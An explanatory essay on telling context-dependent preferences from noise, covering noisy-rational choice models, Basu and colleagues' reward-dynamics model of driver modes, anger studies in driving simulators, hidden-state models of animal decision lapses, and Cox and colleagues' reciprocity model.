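# Do people's preferences change with how others behave? Telling context-dependent preferences from noise

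## Preferences, reward functions and noisy answers

A context-dependent preference is one that varies with the situation in which a person chooses, for instance with how other people have just behaved. Economists encounter such preferences when they study neighbourhoods, families and markets, and roboticists encounter them when they build machines that should act as their users would like. Both must infer what people want from what they choose or say. This is difficult when somebody who usually gives one answer gives the opposite one, because the answer alone doesn't show why.

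For example, a driver may normally keep a long distance from other cars and refuse to overtake on a busy road, but want to overtake after several minutes behind a slow car. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık et al., 2019) describes much the same situation and suggests that impatient drivers may give more weight to efficiency, relative to avoiding collisions, than they usually do.

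The driver's preference may have changed. It may instead have stayed the same but depended on the situation all along, so that the driver always wanted to overtake slow cars and never wanted to overtake others. The answer may also have been an error. The driver might have misjudged the gap or pressed the wrong button, and would give the usual answer to the same question a minute later.

### Preferences and answers

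A preference is a person's ordering of options by how much they want them, as distinct from any one answer they give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it similarly, as a subjective evaluation that compares one item with another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Under that definition, whatever a person picks is what they prefer, so the possibility that they chose in error is ruled out before anyone collects data. Economists have largely not followed Samuelson this far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though philosophers still dispute what economists mean by "preference".

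Logicians usually define preference so that a person who prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. So if someone gives opposite answers to the same question, their preference may have changed between the answers, one answer may have misreported it, or they may be indifferent and answer either way.

The two questions may also have offered different options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether somebody prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to make a fire or build a shelter. Overtaking is ambiguous in the same way. If the options are simply "overtake" and "stay behind", the driver's ordering has flipped. But if "overtake a crawling car" and "overtake a car at the speed limit" are separate options, the driver's answers are consistent because they respond to different questions.

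### Reward functions, modes and contexts

Roboticists usually represent a preference by a reward function, a formula that scores a course of behaviour so that higher scores mean more preferred. The course of behaviour, or trajectory, is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. The formula picks out measurable features of the trajectory, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

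R = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Basu and colleagues used five features: closeness to the edges of the road, speed, position relative to the lane centres, closeness to other cars, and alignment with the road. The features are the same for everyone, so learning a person's preference means estimating the weights that person gives them.

Suppose the driver behind the slow car considers two features, time saved and closeness to other cars. With invented numbers, overtaking scores 3 on time saved and 2 on closeness, while staying behind scores 0 on both. The driver's usual weights are 1 for time and −2 for closeness, so overtaking has a reward of 3 − 4 = −1, against 0 for staying behind, and the driver prefers to stay. If impatience halves the weight on closeness to −1, the reward of overtaking becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and the driver prefers to overtake.

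A mode is an unobserved state of the person, such as calm or hurried, that determines which reward function governs their choices at that moment. A mode-dependent preference, in the form Basu and colleagues proposed, consists of several reward functions, one per mode, and a rule for moving between modes. Context is the situation in which a person gives an answer, here chiefly how other agents have just behaved. A researcher can film the context, vary it or hold it constant, but can only infer the mode. The context doesn't determine the mode, since a driver who has just been cut off may turn aggressive or stay calm. A mode may also have a cause unrelated to other road users, as with the usually timid driver in a hurry whom Bıyık (2022) mentions in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*.

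A single set of weights can also produce the reversal. We can keep the usual weights of 1 and −2 and add a third feature, with a weight of 2, that equals 1 when the manoeuvre passes a car driving far below the limit. Overtaking the slow car then earns 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, as before, and overtaking any other car still earns −1. Economists' models of reciprocity, in which people want to repay good or bad treatment, also include others' conduct in a single fixed formula.

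### Comparisons and ratings

Researchers cannot observe a person's reward function directly, so they ask questions. In a pairwise comparison, the person chooses which of two options they prefer. In the driving work, the options are usually two short videos of a car. A rating is a score for a single option. For example, Basu and colleagues showed people a trajectory and asked how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "I would like to ride this car."

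A comparison yields at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. A seven-point rating can yield up to about 2.8 bits, but a comparison can distinguish two trajectories that would get the same rating.

Ratings also depend on how a person uses the scale. Bıyık models a rating as the band the reward falls into, with cut-points between the bands and some randomness in the result. If the labels are "bad", "neutral" and "good", with cut-points at −1 and 1, then under one common form of randomness an option with a reward of 0 is rated "neutral" about 46% of the time and gets each of the other labels about 27% of the time. In this model, only the distance between the reward and the cut-points matters. If an irritated person marks more harshly, raising every cut-point by one, their ratings change just as they would if the reward of every option fell by one. Their ordering of the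 options need not have changed. Comparisons avoid this problem because lowering the reward of both options by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them.

### The choice rule

The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the noisy-rational model, the assumption that people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage in reward. Its standard formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

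where P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A. The formula goes by several names. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, and statisticians still call it the Bradley–Terry model. Psychologists and economists often credit R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom of 1959 leads to the same rule: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which further options are on offer. Engineers now use it to rank sports players and to train language models on people's judgements of their responses.

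| Reward gap, R(A) − R(B) | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

With no gap, the person picks each option half the time. With a gap of 1, they pick the better option about 73% of the time and the worse one about 27%. Under the usual weights, overtaking trails by 1, so the rule predicts that the driver will overtake about 27% of the time even if nothing has changed. Under the impatient weights, the figure is about 73%. One decision to overtake therefore favours the impatient weights over the usual ones by only about 2.7 to 1.

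The formula uses only the gap in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every option changes no prediction. Many researchers multiply the gap by a coefficient that expresses how consistently the person answers. When the coefficient is zero the answers are random, and as it grows they become nearly certain. But doubling the coefficient has the same effect as doubling every weight in the reward function, so even unlimited data of this kind could not determine both the coefficient and the scale of the weights. The technical term is that the two are not separately identifiable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) mostly leave the coefficient out for this reason in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

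So if the driver's rate of choosing to overtake rises from 27% to 40% behind a slow car, we cannot tell from the rule alone whether the driver now minds overtaking less or is answering more carelessly. Greater carelessness, as this coefficient represents it, moves the rate towards 50% but never past it, so carelessness alone could not explain a rise to 73%.

### What the randomness absorbs

A second derivation of the choice rule makes clearer what its randomness represents. Suppose each option has a utility, its value to the person at the moment of choice, and the person always picks the option with the higher utility. The researcher sees only part of that utility. In the documentation of Stata, a statistics package, the formula is U = V + ε, where V is the observed component of utility and ε stands for the unobserved components, which the researcher treats as random. If each option's ε is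 drawn independently from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the result is exactly the choice rule above. On this account the person need not make any mistakes, because the randomness represents what the researcher has left out.

Suppose a driver always overtakes slow cars and never overtakes others, and a quarter of the questions involve a slow car. A researcher who does not record the speed of the car ahead sees a driver who chooses to overtake 25% of the time. The choice rule turns that into a reward gap of about −1.1, which wrongly suggests that the driver moderately dislikes overtaking and is quite inconsistent. An unrecorded change of mode causes the same problem. Basu and colleagues note that when a user's preference shifts between questions, the shift shows up as noise in any method that fits a single reward function.

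The usual formula can also leave out what happens after a clip ends. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another shows a car avoiding such a crash but getting scraped. The formula adds up the reward within each clip, so it penalises the scrape and gives a higher score to the car about to hit the wall. Under that formula, a viewer who prefers the clip with the scrape appears to be mistaken, though most people would probably share that preference. Knox and colleagues also collected people's comparisons of clips in a simple grid-world task. A formula that scores how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted those comparisons better than the usual sum did.

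We therefore define noise narrowly, as the variation in answers that remains when the person, the options and the context are all held fixed. A person's mode counts as part of the person, so a switch from calm to hurried is not noise, even if it looks like noise to a researcher who cannot see it. The scatter around a fitted reward function is usually larger than the noise, because it also includes the effects of everything the function omits.

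### How others' behaviour can alter a choice

Other people's behavior can change what someone chooses without changing what they want. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) distinguishes three ways one agent's actions can affect another's decision: through constraints, expectations and preferences.

Constraints limit which options are feasible. Manski's examples include congestion, where each additional person on a road slows everyone else down. The slow car constrains the driver behind it in the same way. Perhaps the driver has always preferred cruising at the limit to overtaking, and overtaking to crawling. On an ordinary day the driver can cruise and so never overtakes. When the slow car makes cruising impossible, the driver overtakes because it is the next best option.

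Expectations are beliefs about what will happen, and people revise them by watching others. An insurer, for example, infers something about a customer's health from the policy the customer buys. Similarly, a driver behind the slow car may infer from its hesitant movement that the person ahead is lost and about to brake without warning. Following now seems more dangerous than passing because the driver's beliefs have changed, though the driver wants safety as much as before.

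In a preference interaction, how a person ranks the available options depends on what others do. Manski mentions conformism, jealousy and paternalism as examples. Another would be a driver who overtakes out of irritation, when their options and their beliefs about the risks have not changed. Of the three routes, only this one can be a change of preference.

Even so, Manski's definition covers more than changes in what somebody values, because it includes any preference ordering that depends on others' actions. Where no law settles which side of the road to drive on, for example, each driver prefers whichever side the others use, but throughout wants only to avoid a collision. The definition therefore covers both a driver whose preference changed behind the slow car and one whose preference had always depended on the speed of the car ahead.

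Manski argues more broadly that outcome data can seldom distinguish the routes, because many processes, including some with no social influence, would produce the same observed behaviour. He recommends controlled experiments and careful questions about how people perceive their situation. A pairwise comparison of two finished videos already helps separate the routes. Both options are available, so the slow car has not removed either, and each video shows how its manoeuvre turns out, which leaves less room for viewers' expectations to differ. Viewers may still have different expectations about what happens after the clip ends.

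## The view that people switch between several sets of preferences

Basu and colleagues argue that drivers use different reward functions in different situations. In their main example, a car merges aggressively in front of the user's car, and the user chooses to slow down and let it in. The sudden slowing may frustrate them, so when a similar car tries the same manoeuvre later, they prefer a trajectory that keeps it out. Basu and colleagues attribute the first choice to a cooperative reward function and the second to a competitive one, rather than treating the conflict between them as noise. They then try to learn both reward functions and what makes the user switch between them.

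Blending two sets of preferences can be dangerous as well as inaccurate. Bıyık describes a red car turning left across traffic while a truck hides an oncoming blue car. An aggressive driver accelerates and clears the junction before the blue car arrives. A timid driver creeps forward and brakes sharply on seeing it. Both avoid an accident, but a system that learns from a mixture of the two may drive in a way that falls between them and cause one.

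A more flexible formula would solve only part of this problem. A nonlinear reward function (one that is not just a weighted sum of features) can score both the fast turn and the timid turn above the hesitant turn between them, but it still ranks the fast and timid turns in a fixed order. If the same driver sometimes ranks the fast turn first and sometimes the timid one, no single function of the manoeuvre alone fits both rankings, so Bıyık learns several functions.

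### The reward-dynamics model

Basu and colleagues write each mode's reward weights as a vector, w, and apply the noisy-rational rule with the weights of the person's current mode.

Suppose a driver has a calm mode and a hurried mode and cares about two features, clearance from other cars and progress. In this invented example, the calm weights are 0.8 for clearance and 0.3 for progress, and the hurried weights are 0.3 for clearance and 0.8 for progress. A cautious option scores 3 points more than an assertive one on clearance and 3 points less on progress. In calm mode, the cautious option's reward is higher by 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.5, and the driver chooses it 82% of the time. In hurried mode, its reward is lower by 1.5, and the driver chooses it 18% of the time.

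A second set of weights, β, links the mode to recent events. Each mode has a "mode-utility", a weighted sum of the features of the trajectory that the person has just experienced. The higher a mode's utility, the more likely the person is to be in that mode next. Basu and colleagues explain this with a calm driver who gets cut off and thinks that an aggressive driver would have kept a shorter gap and left no room. The thought makes an aggressive mode more likely but not certain, so the mode-utilities determine only probabilities:

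P(hurried) = exp(U_hurried) / (exp(U_hurried) + exp(U_calm))

In our example, let one feature of the last trajectory equal 1 if another car cut in and −1 if it gave way. Its β weight is 0.5 for the hurried mode and −0.5 for the calm mode. If the other car cut in, the two mode-utilities are 0.5 and −0.5, so the driver has a 73% probability of being in hurried mode. If it gave way, the signs reverse and the probability is 27%.

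We predict an answer by weighting each mode's choice rate by the probability of that mode and adding the results. After a cut-off, the driver chooses the cautious option with probability 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.18, or about 35%.

| What the other car just did | Chance of hurried mode | Chance of choosing the cautious option |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 73% | 35% |
| Gave way | 27% | 65% |
| Either, equally often | 50% | 50% |

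A researcher who pools the two situations sees an even split and may conclude that the driver is indifferent or not paying attention, even though the driver has a clear preference at every moment. Recording the context helps, but the visible effect of others' behaviour is still smaller than the difference between the underlying modes. The answers range only from 35% to 65% across the two situations, compared with 18% to 82% across the modes.

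The last component is a matrix, G, which the designer supplies. Its entry G_ij expresses how readily people move from mode i to mode j regardless of what has just happened. The full rule multiplies this tendency by the effect of recent events:

P(next mode is j, given current mode i) ∝ G_ij × exp(U_j)

where the symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. If G allows no movement between modes, the person keeps their initial mode whatever others do. With defensive, neutral and offensive modes, a designer might allow moves only between neighbours, so that a defensive driver has to pass through neutral before turning offensive. For the mode at the very start, Basu and colleagues use the long-run share of time that G alone would give each mode.

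G also determines whether moods last. If it gives a weight of 0.8 to staying in a mode and 0.2 to leaving it, a hurried driver who meets a courteous one stays hurried about 60% of the time. If every entry is one half, the figure falls to 27%, the same as the chance that a calm driver becomes hurried after the same encounter. Basu and colleagues used one half throughout in their implementation, so the next mode depends on the most recent trajectory and not on the previous mode.

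They call the pair (w, β) a person's reward dynamics. The pair stays constant. On this view, a driver has a stable set of modes and stable triggers for them, and only the active reward function changes.

### Hierarchical queries

A single comparison of two short clips gives the viewer little time to become frustrated. Basu and colleagues therefore designed "hierarchical queries" to let a mood develop and then record its effect. The viewer first watches a demonstration, such as a car cutting in, without answering a question. The viewer then chooses between two continuations of that demonstration. Finally, the viewer chooses between two continuations of the selected trajectory, so the first answer helps create the situation in which the viewer gives the second.

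The demonstration must also remove any mood left over from the previous query. Basu and colleagues assume it does, because in their model the next mode depends only on the current experience.

Nobody observes the modes, so the probability of a pair of answers is a sum over every sequence of modes that could have produced them. With the uniform G, the formula for answers a₁ and a₂ is

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | demonstration) × P(a₁ | m₁) × P(m₂ | first chosen trajectory) × P(a₂ | m₂)

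where the sum runs over all combinations of the modes m₁ and m₂ during the two comparisons. For other choices of G, the sum also covers the mode during the demonstration, and the chance of m₂ depends on m₁ too.

Suppose our driver watches a car cut in and chooses the cautious continuation. This lets a second car push in, and the driver then chooses the assertive continuation. Four sequences of modes could have produced these two answers.

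| Mode at first comparison | Mode at second comparison | Probability of this path and these answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 1.1% |
| Calm | Hurried | 13.1% |
| Hurried | Calm | 0.7% |
| Hurried | Hurried | 8.0% |

The total is about 23%. A change from calm to hurried accounts for more than half of it, so that is the most likely explanation. But the driver may well have been hurried all along and given one uncharacteristic answer. A single query can't show which explanation is right, so the method has to combine many queries.

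### Learning the modes from answers

The learning procedure starts by treating all permitted values of w and β as equally plausible. After each query, it multiplies the plausibility of each candidate pair by the probability of the observed answers under that pair. Bıyık limits the length of each weight vector to 1, which keeps the set of candidates bounded.

If we swap the labels "calm" and "hurried" in both w and β, every predicted answer stays the same. The data therefore cannot favour one labelling, and without a further rule the procedure would find two equally good solutions that differ only in their labels. Averaging them would give both modes weights of 0.55 for clearance and 0.55 for progress, which describe neither mode. Basu and colleagues avoid this by requiring the first β weight of mode 1 to exceed that of mode 2, and so on. In the example, the hurried mode has the higher weight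 on cut-offs and becomes mode 1. The rule fixes the labels but does not show that two modes exist. Basu and colleagues also leave open whether the modes can in principle be recovered from answers of this kind.

They choose each new query by "volume removal". When answers arrive, candidates that gave them a low probability lose most of their plausibility, and the total falls. The procedure looks for the query with the largest expected fall, which works out as

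expected removal = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four possible answer pairs, averaged over the current candidates. If one pair is certain, asking the question removes nothing. If all four pairs have a probability of 25%, the expected removal is 0.75, the maximum. The procedure therefore prefers questions whose answers it can't predict.

Bıyık's thesis points out that a question with two identical options maximizes this criterion because its answer is unpredictable, even though the answer reveals nothing about the person. Even when the options differ, the criterion tends to select pairs that are nearly equal in reward. This matters for separating modes from noise, because people answer such close calls less consistently. Bıyık recommends choosing queries by mutual information, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights.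 He notes that this would also work for hierarchical queries, though the published experiments used volume removal.

### Results with simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose true weights they knew. Each experiment used five simulated users with two modes. They measured success by the alignment between the learned and true weights, which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

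In the first experiment, the researchers generated features at random rather than from driving trajectories. The users were "oracles", who always moved to the likelier mode and gave the likelier answer. The learned weights converged on the true ones. The next experiment used driving trajectories, with a database of 10,000 randomly generated hierarchical queries. One mode's reward weights were learned faster when queries were chosen by volume removal than when they were drawn at random.

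Basu and colleagues then made the users noisy, so that they answered according to the model's probabilities. The method still recovered both reward functions and the transition weights. It also worked when users spent unequal amounts of time in the two modes, for example 80% in one, although the calculations assumed an even split. It learned a mode's weights faster when the user visited that mode more often.

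The transition weights, which would show whether other drivers' behaviour alters preferences, converged slowly. The worked example suggests they are hard to learn because β affects the answers only through its effect on the mode. Replacing a courteous driver with an aggressive one raises the chance of hurried mode by 46 percentage points but lowers the cautious option's share by only about 30, and each answer is just a yes or no. The plots for noisy users extend to 2,000 queries, or 4,000 answers, far more than most volunteers would tolerate.

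These results show that the method can find modes in users who have them. The simulated users followed the same equations that the method assumed, so their answers are not evidence that real drivers have modes. When Basu and colleagues tried the method on ten people, they found no significant effect of mode on ratings.

### Drivers who stay angry

Better evidence that real drivers have something like modes comes from research on anger. In one simulator experiment, 96 people drove twice through a virtual town. On the first drive, oncoming traffic and a slow vehicle ahead forced half of them to travel far more slowly than they would have chosen. On the second drive, the participants again followed slower vehicles and met new traffic events. The delayed drivers became angrier than the control group, and later they approached hazards with less caution and attempted more dangerous overtaking.

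Nothing in the second drive provoked either group, so the current traffic does not explain why they drove differently. The earlier delay still affected driving, even in situations unlike the delay itself, as we would expect if it had changed the driver's mode.

*Drivers display anger-congruent attention to potential traffic hazards* replicated the work with two groups of 12. The researchers provoked one group, then had both groups complete a neutral drive in which cars emerged from driveways and pedestrians stepped into the road. The provoked drivers' anger rose more than the control group's and stayed raised throughout the neutral drive. This fits poorly with the simplified version of the reward-dynamics model, because a G with equal entries leaves out the persistence that the experiments found. If anger lasts through an entire neutral drive, a short demonstration clip may not reset a viewer's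 mood.

Persistent anger still doesn't show that the drivers valued safety less. They may have overestimated the gaps in traffic or handled the car worse. The replication also tracked eye movements, and its title reports that attention shifted in line with anger. If angry drivers look at different things, they base their decisions on different information, so a riskier manoeuvre may reflect a change in expectations rather than preferences.

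*Situational (state) anger and driving* bears on whether anger impairs driving skill. Fifteen licensed drivers used a simulator twice, once after recalling an event that had made them angry and once after recalling a neutral one. When angry, they crossed more yellow lights and tended to drive faster, though the difference in speed was not statistically significant. Their performance in emergency manoeuvres did not change, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. The researchers concluded that anger increases risk-taking. Caring less about safety would explain these results, but so would greater confidence of clearing the junction in time. Because the anger came from a memory, the study shows that a mood can alter driving, but not that other drivers' behaviour caused the mood.

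The psychologists Stephens and Groeger varied the identity of a slow vehicle ahead of participants in an experiment and found that it affected how they drove. Participants left more room behind an ambulance than behind a work van. They followed learner drivers dangerously closely but stayed farther back from a similar car without learner markings. Their anger ratings also differed. Stephens and Groeger concluded that anger depends on the offending driver's perceived status as well as their behavior.

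The learner result is harder to explain by expectations about danger. Learners are more likely than most drivers to brake unexpectedly or stall, so someone concerned only with avoiding a collision should leave them extra room, but the participants left less room. They may have put less weight on clearance because they were irritated. They may instead have been trying to hurry the learner along, which requires no change in values.

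The experiment also exposes a gap in the driving model, because none of the five features Basu and colleagues used records what kind of vehicle is ahead. An ambulance and a learner's car that move identically have identical features, so no choice of β could make the model treat one as more provoking than the other. A designer would have to add the other driver's identity as a feature.

All of these studies recorded changed behaviour, and the yellow-light and learner results at least suggest changed values. None of them had drivers choose between the same two manoeuvres in both moods.

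### Hidden states behind apparent lapses

Researchers who study perception also have to choose between explaining behavior as noise and explaining it by hidden states. Their subjects sometimes make mistakes even when the evidence is obvious. In experiments with rodents, these "lapses" can occur on 10–20% of trials. The classic lapse model assumes that lapses are independent and that the animal has the same chance of not paying attention on every trial.

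Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this assumption on 37 mice. Each mouse turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, and earned water for a correct answer. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state persists or changes from trial to trial with fixed probabilities. Each state has its own weights for the pattern, a general bias to one side, and the previous trial's choice and pattern. Within a state, the choice formula has the same S-shape as the noisy-rational rule.

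A model with three states predicted new data better than the classic lapse model for every mouse. In one state, which the researchers called "engaged", the animal relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, it leaned strongly left or right. One typical mouse was correct 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% of the time in the biased states. Most of the errors that had looked like isolated lapses came in long stretches. Across the group, engaged periods typically lasted 24 trials and biased ones 12 or 13, whereas under the classic model with a 20% lapse rate, a run of lapses would last 1.25 trials on average.

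A three-state model can produce exactly the same overall curve of choices against stimulus strength as the classic lapse model, much as our driver's two modes average out to a coin flip. Averages therefore couldn't have distinguished the two models, but the order of the trials did.

Ashwood and colleagues also checked whether the model was artificially dividing a gradual drift into discrete states. A model in which the weights changed slightly on every trial predicted the data less well for all 37 mice. Response times, which the researchers had not used in the fitting, also differed between engaged and biased states in every mouse, which supports the idea that the states reflect something real in the animal.

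People showed a weaker version of the pattern. In a task comparing the motion of two clouds of dots, a model with two or three states fitted 24 of 27 participants better than the classic lapse model. In the two-state model, participants leaned towards answering "more" in one state and "less" in the other, and they typically switched six times per session.

These findings make it reasonable to look for hidden states before calling an inconsistent answer noise, but they do not show that the animals' values changed. A mouse that keeps turning the wheel left when the pattern is on the right gets less water, and nothing suggests that it has stopped wanting water. The weights describe how the mouse turns evidence into a choice, and we can infer little from them about what it is trying to get.

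Other researchers explain lapses without any change of goal. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, argue that rats deliberately try uncertain actions in case they bring a reward. When the researchers changed the size or probability of the reward for one action, only the lapses involving that action changed, as the exploration account predicts. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* examines the choices of 152 rats and attributes some lapses to biases left by earlier trials. On either account, an animal with a constant goal makes errors that are not purely random.

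Later work has looked for what causes the switches. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice on running wheels ranged from drowsy to highly alert and again moved between several performance states. According to the title, these states are linked to the mice's arousal and movements. In 2026, *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* used the same kind of hidden-state model to study the effects of psychedelic drugs.

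The closest parallel to the reward-dynamics model is the model in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025). Its rule for the next state combines a baseline tendency to move from each state to each other state with a weighted sum of recent events. The baseline corresponds to G and the event weights to β, but Mohammadi and colleagues estimated the baseline from data, whereas Basu and colleagues left it to the designer. Letting recent events influence the switches improved predictions by about 0.015 bits per trial, a small gain that over 400 trials makes the observed choices about 64 times more probable.

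Mohammadi and colleagues studied 37 mice in a task where the pattern favoured one side for a stretch of trials and then switched to the other without warning. The mice spent about 72% of their time in states that leaned towards the side that was more likely at the time, and typically took about nine trials to reach such a state after a change. The context clearly shifted the animals' choices, but it probably changed their expectations and not their goal, since leaning left when the answer is usually "left" is a sensible way to earn water.

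Another of their results may reflect a change in how much the mice valued water. Mice that had recently earned more rewards were more likely to become disengaged, and Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the animals had drunk enough. However, the best-fitting model gave most of its weight to rewards from the last several trials, which seems a short time for a mouse to become full. Disengagement also became more common towards the end of sessions, which fits satiety better, though fatigue might have the same effect.

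### Recovering several reward functions

Choice rules alone cannot show that an animal's goals have changed. Some newer methods estimate the goals directly by finding reward functions that would make the observed behaviour sensible. This approach, inverse reinforcement learning, traditionally assumes one fixed reward function. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) instead recover several reward functions, using a small neural network to estimate which one is active at each step.

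Their main test used ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. Water was available at one end point, but only once every 90 seconds. The method found three reward functions, which the researchers labelled water-seeking, returning home and exploring. Two earlier methods had found matching modes in the same data, even though one let rewards change smoothly and the other used distinct switches. The new method also predicted unseen movements better than the switching method.

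Sheng and colleagues also simulated frustration, which is closer to the case of the driver behind a slow car. An agent on a five-by-five grid headed for a goal but sometimes ran into barriers. Each barrier added one to a hidden counter and raised the probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. The method tracked the growing frustration and detected the switches. A competing method with no memory beyond the current state predicted the moves almost as well but was less accurate at recovering the reward for giving up. The reward-dynamics model has a similar weakness. Its β weights depend only on the last trajectory, so it would have difficulty describing a driver who tolerates one slow car but loses patience at the fourth.

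Of the animal studies, the maze study comes closest to showing that values change, because each mode has its own reward function. But a mouse that has just drunk and must wait 90 seconds has good reason to go elsewhere, so a single reward function that included thirst and the time since the last drink might predict the same journeys. The switches were also not triggered by another agent's behaviour, the kind of cause that Basu and colleagues had in mind.

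A third test shows that statistical modes can differ without a change in preference. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It divided the movements into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, and fitted a separate reward function to each. The operators presumably had the same goal throughout, to move the object, and the phases were steps towards it.

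## The view that one stable preference already takes others' conduct into account

A driver who lets courteous drivers merge and shuts out rude ones may be acting on a single, stable preference for helping people who behave well and obstructing people who don't. On this view, people have preferences about others' conduct, just as they do about speed or comfort. Courteous and rude drivers present different situations, so the driver treats them differently even though the preference stays the same.

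Economists turned to this view partly because people in laboratory games respond to more than the money. In an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, a proposer could offer to keep 8 units and give 2 to a responder, who could accept or leave both with nothing. Of the 45 responders, 20 rejected this offer when the proposer's only alternative was an even split, but only 4 did when the alternative was to keep all 10 units. A reward function that contains only the two final payoffs cannot explain the difference, because the offer was the same in both games.

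### The emotional-state model

Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2006), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, proposed a formula that can. Two people move in turn, and the second mover ends up with a payoff of m while the first mover gets y. In the simplest version, the second mover's utility is

u = m + θy

where θ is the second mover's emotional state. If θ is 0.3, the second mover would pay up to 30 cents to give the other person a dollar. If θ is −0.3, they would pay up to 30 cents to take a dollar away. At zero, they care only about their own payoff.

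The full formula adds a curvature parameter, α, which can be at most 1:

u(m, y) = (m^α + θy^α) / α

When α equals 1, the formula reduces to the simple version. When α is 0, the formula would divide by zero, so Cox and colleagues use m × y^θ instead. When α is below 1, the amount a person will give up to give the other person one more unit also depends on who has more. That amount is θ × (m/y)^(1−α), which equals θ when the two payoffs are equal and rises as the person gets further ahead.

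The emotional state depends on kindness and status. Kindness, r, is the best payoff that the second mover can still secure after the first mover's choice, minus a neutral benchmark. Status, s, covers accepted differences in what people are entitled to, as when the first mover has earned the role by doing well in a quiz. Cox and colleagues predict that θ rises with both. In the games where only kindness varies, they write

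θ = θ₀ + a × r + ε

where θ₀ is the person's attitude before anyone has done anything, a is sensitivity to kindness, and ε is a random term for individual differences. Their calculations treat every choice as independent, even when the same person made ten of them. Differences between people and one person's inconsistency therefore end up in the same term.

### A kind move and an unkind one

Cox and colleagues applied the model to a game in which two firms choose how much to produce. The first firm picks an output x, and the second firm sees it and picks q. Each firm earns 24 − x − q per unit, so the first firm's profit is (24 − x − q) × x and the second's is (24 − x − q) × q. A low x is generous because it leaves more of the market to the second firm.

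The data came from 220 rounds played by randomly matched pairs. The best-fitting values were 0.285 for α, 0.789 for a, and 5.67 for the neutral output. The second firm can earn at most 84 if the first firm produces the neutral output, 100 if it produces 4, and 36 if it produces 12. Cox and colleagues calculate kindness by subtracting 84 from the best available profit and dividing the result by 90, the full range of the best available profits. Kindness is therefore (100 − 84)/90 = 0.18 when the first firm produces 4 and (36 − 84)/90 = −0.53 when it produces 12. Multiplying kindness by 0.789 gives the emotional states below. The last column shows the whole-number output that maximises the formula when ε is zero.

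| First firm's output | Emotional state | Selfish reply (own profit, other's profit) | Model's reply (own profit, other's profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 10 (100, 40) | 9 (99, 44) |
| 12 | −0.42 | 6 (36, 72) | 8 (32, 48) |

After the generous move, the second firm gives up 1 unit of profit so that the first firm gains 4. After the greedy move, it gives up 4 units to reduce the first firm's profit by 24.

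The real players were more inclined to punish than to reward. They produced more than the selfish reply in 125 of the 220 rounds and less in only 21. Dislike of inequality can't fully explain this. When the first firm produced 8, a reply of 8 maximised the second firm's profit and gave both firms equal profits, yet 11 of the 38 replies were higher.

### Estimates from other games

Cox and colleagues fitted the model to six data sets in all. Five of them vary either the first mover's conduct or status.

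| Game | Curvature, α | Estimated effect on θ | p-value for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.29 | Kindness: 0.79 | below 0.0000001 |
| Offers with different alternatives | 0.10 | Kindness: 1.27 | below 0.0001 |
| Offers with random or earned roles | 0.35 | Kindness: 0.52 | 0.025 |
| Giving away money received or earned | 0.08 | Earned money: −0.46 | below 0.0001 |
| Giving or taking, then rewarding or punishing | 0.29 | Kindness: 1.18 | 0.07 |

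The kindness effects are in different units, so we can't compare their sizes directly. They all have the predicted sign, but some of the evidence is thin. The result for random and earned roles depends on two rejections among 24 offers in one condition and none among 24 in the other. In the last game, which had 30 pairs, Cox and colleagues moved three observations to choices the model could predict.

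They also estimated the parameters separately for each game, so the results show that the formula can describe each data set, but not that one person's parameters stay the same from game to game.

### Two readings of the formula

Cox and colleagues write that other people's behaviour alters a person's emotional state, θ, and with it the person's attitude to others' payoffs. We can also describe this as one stable preference by substituting the rule for θ into the utility formula. This gives a single fixed function of my payoff, your payoff, how kindly you treated me, and our relative status. The shifting and stable versions predict exactly the same choices, so no choice data of this kind could favour one over the other.

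The reward-dynamics model of the previous section also has parameters that stay constant while the active weights change. However, its modes are hidden and can persist after their cause has gone, whereas in Cox and colleagues' model the same treatment produces the same average attitude whatever happened earlier.

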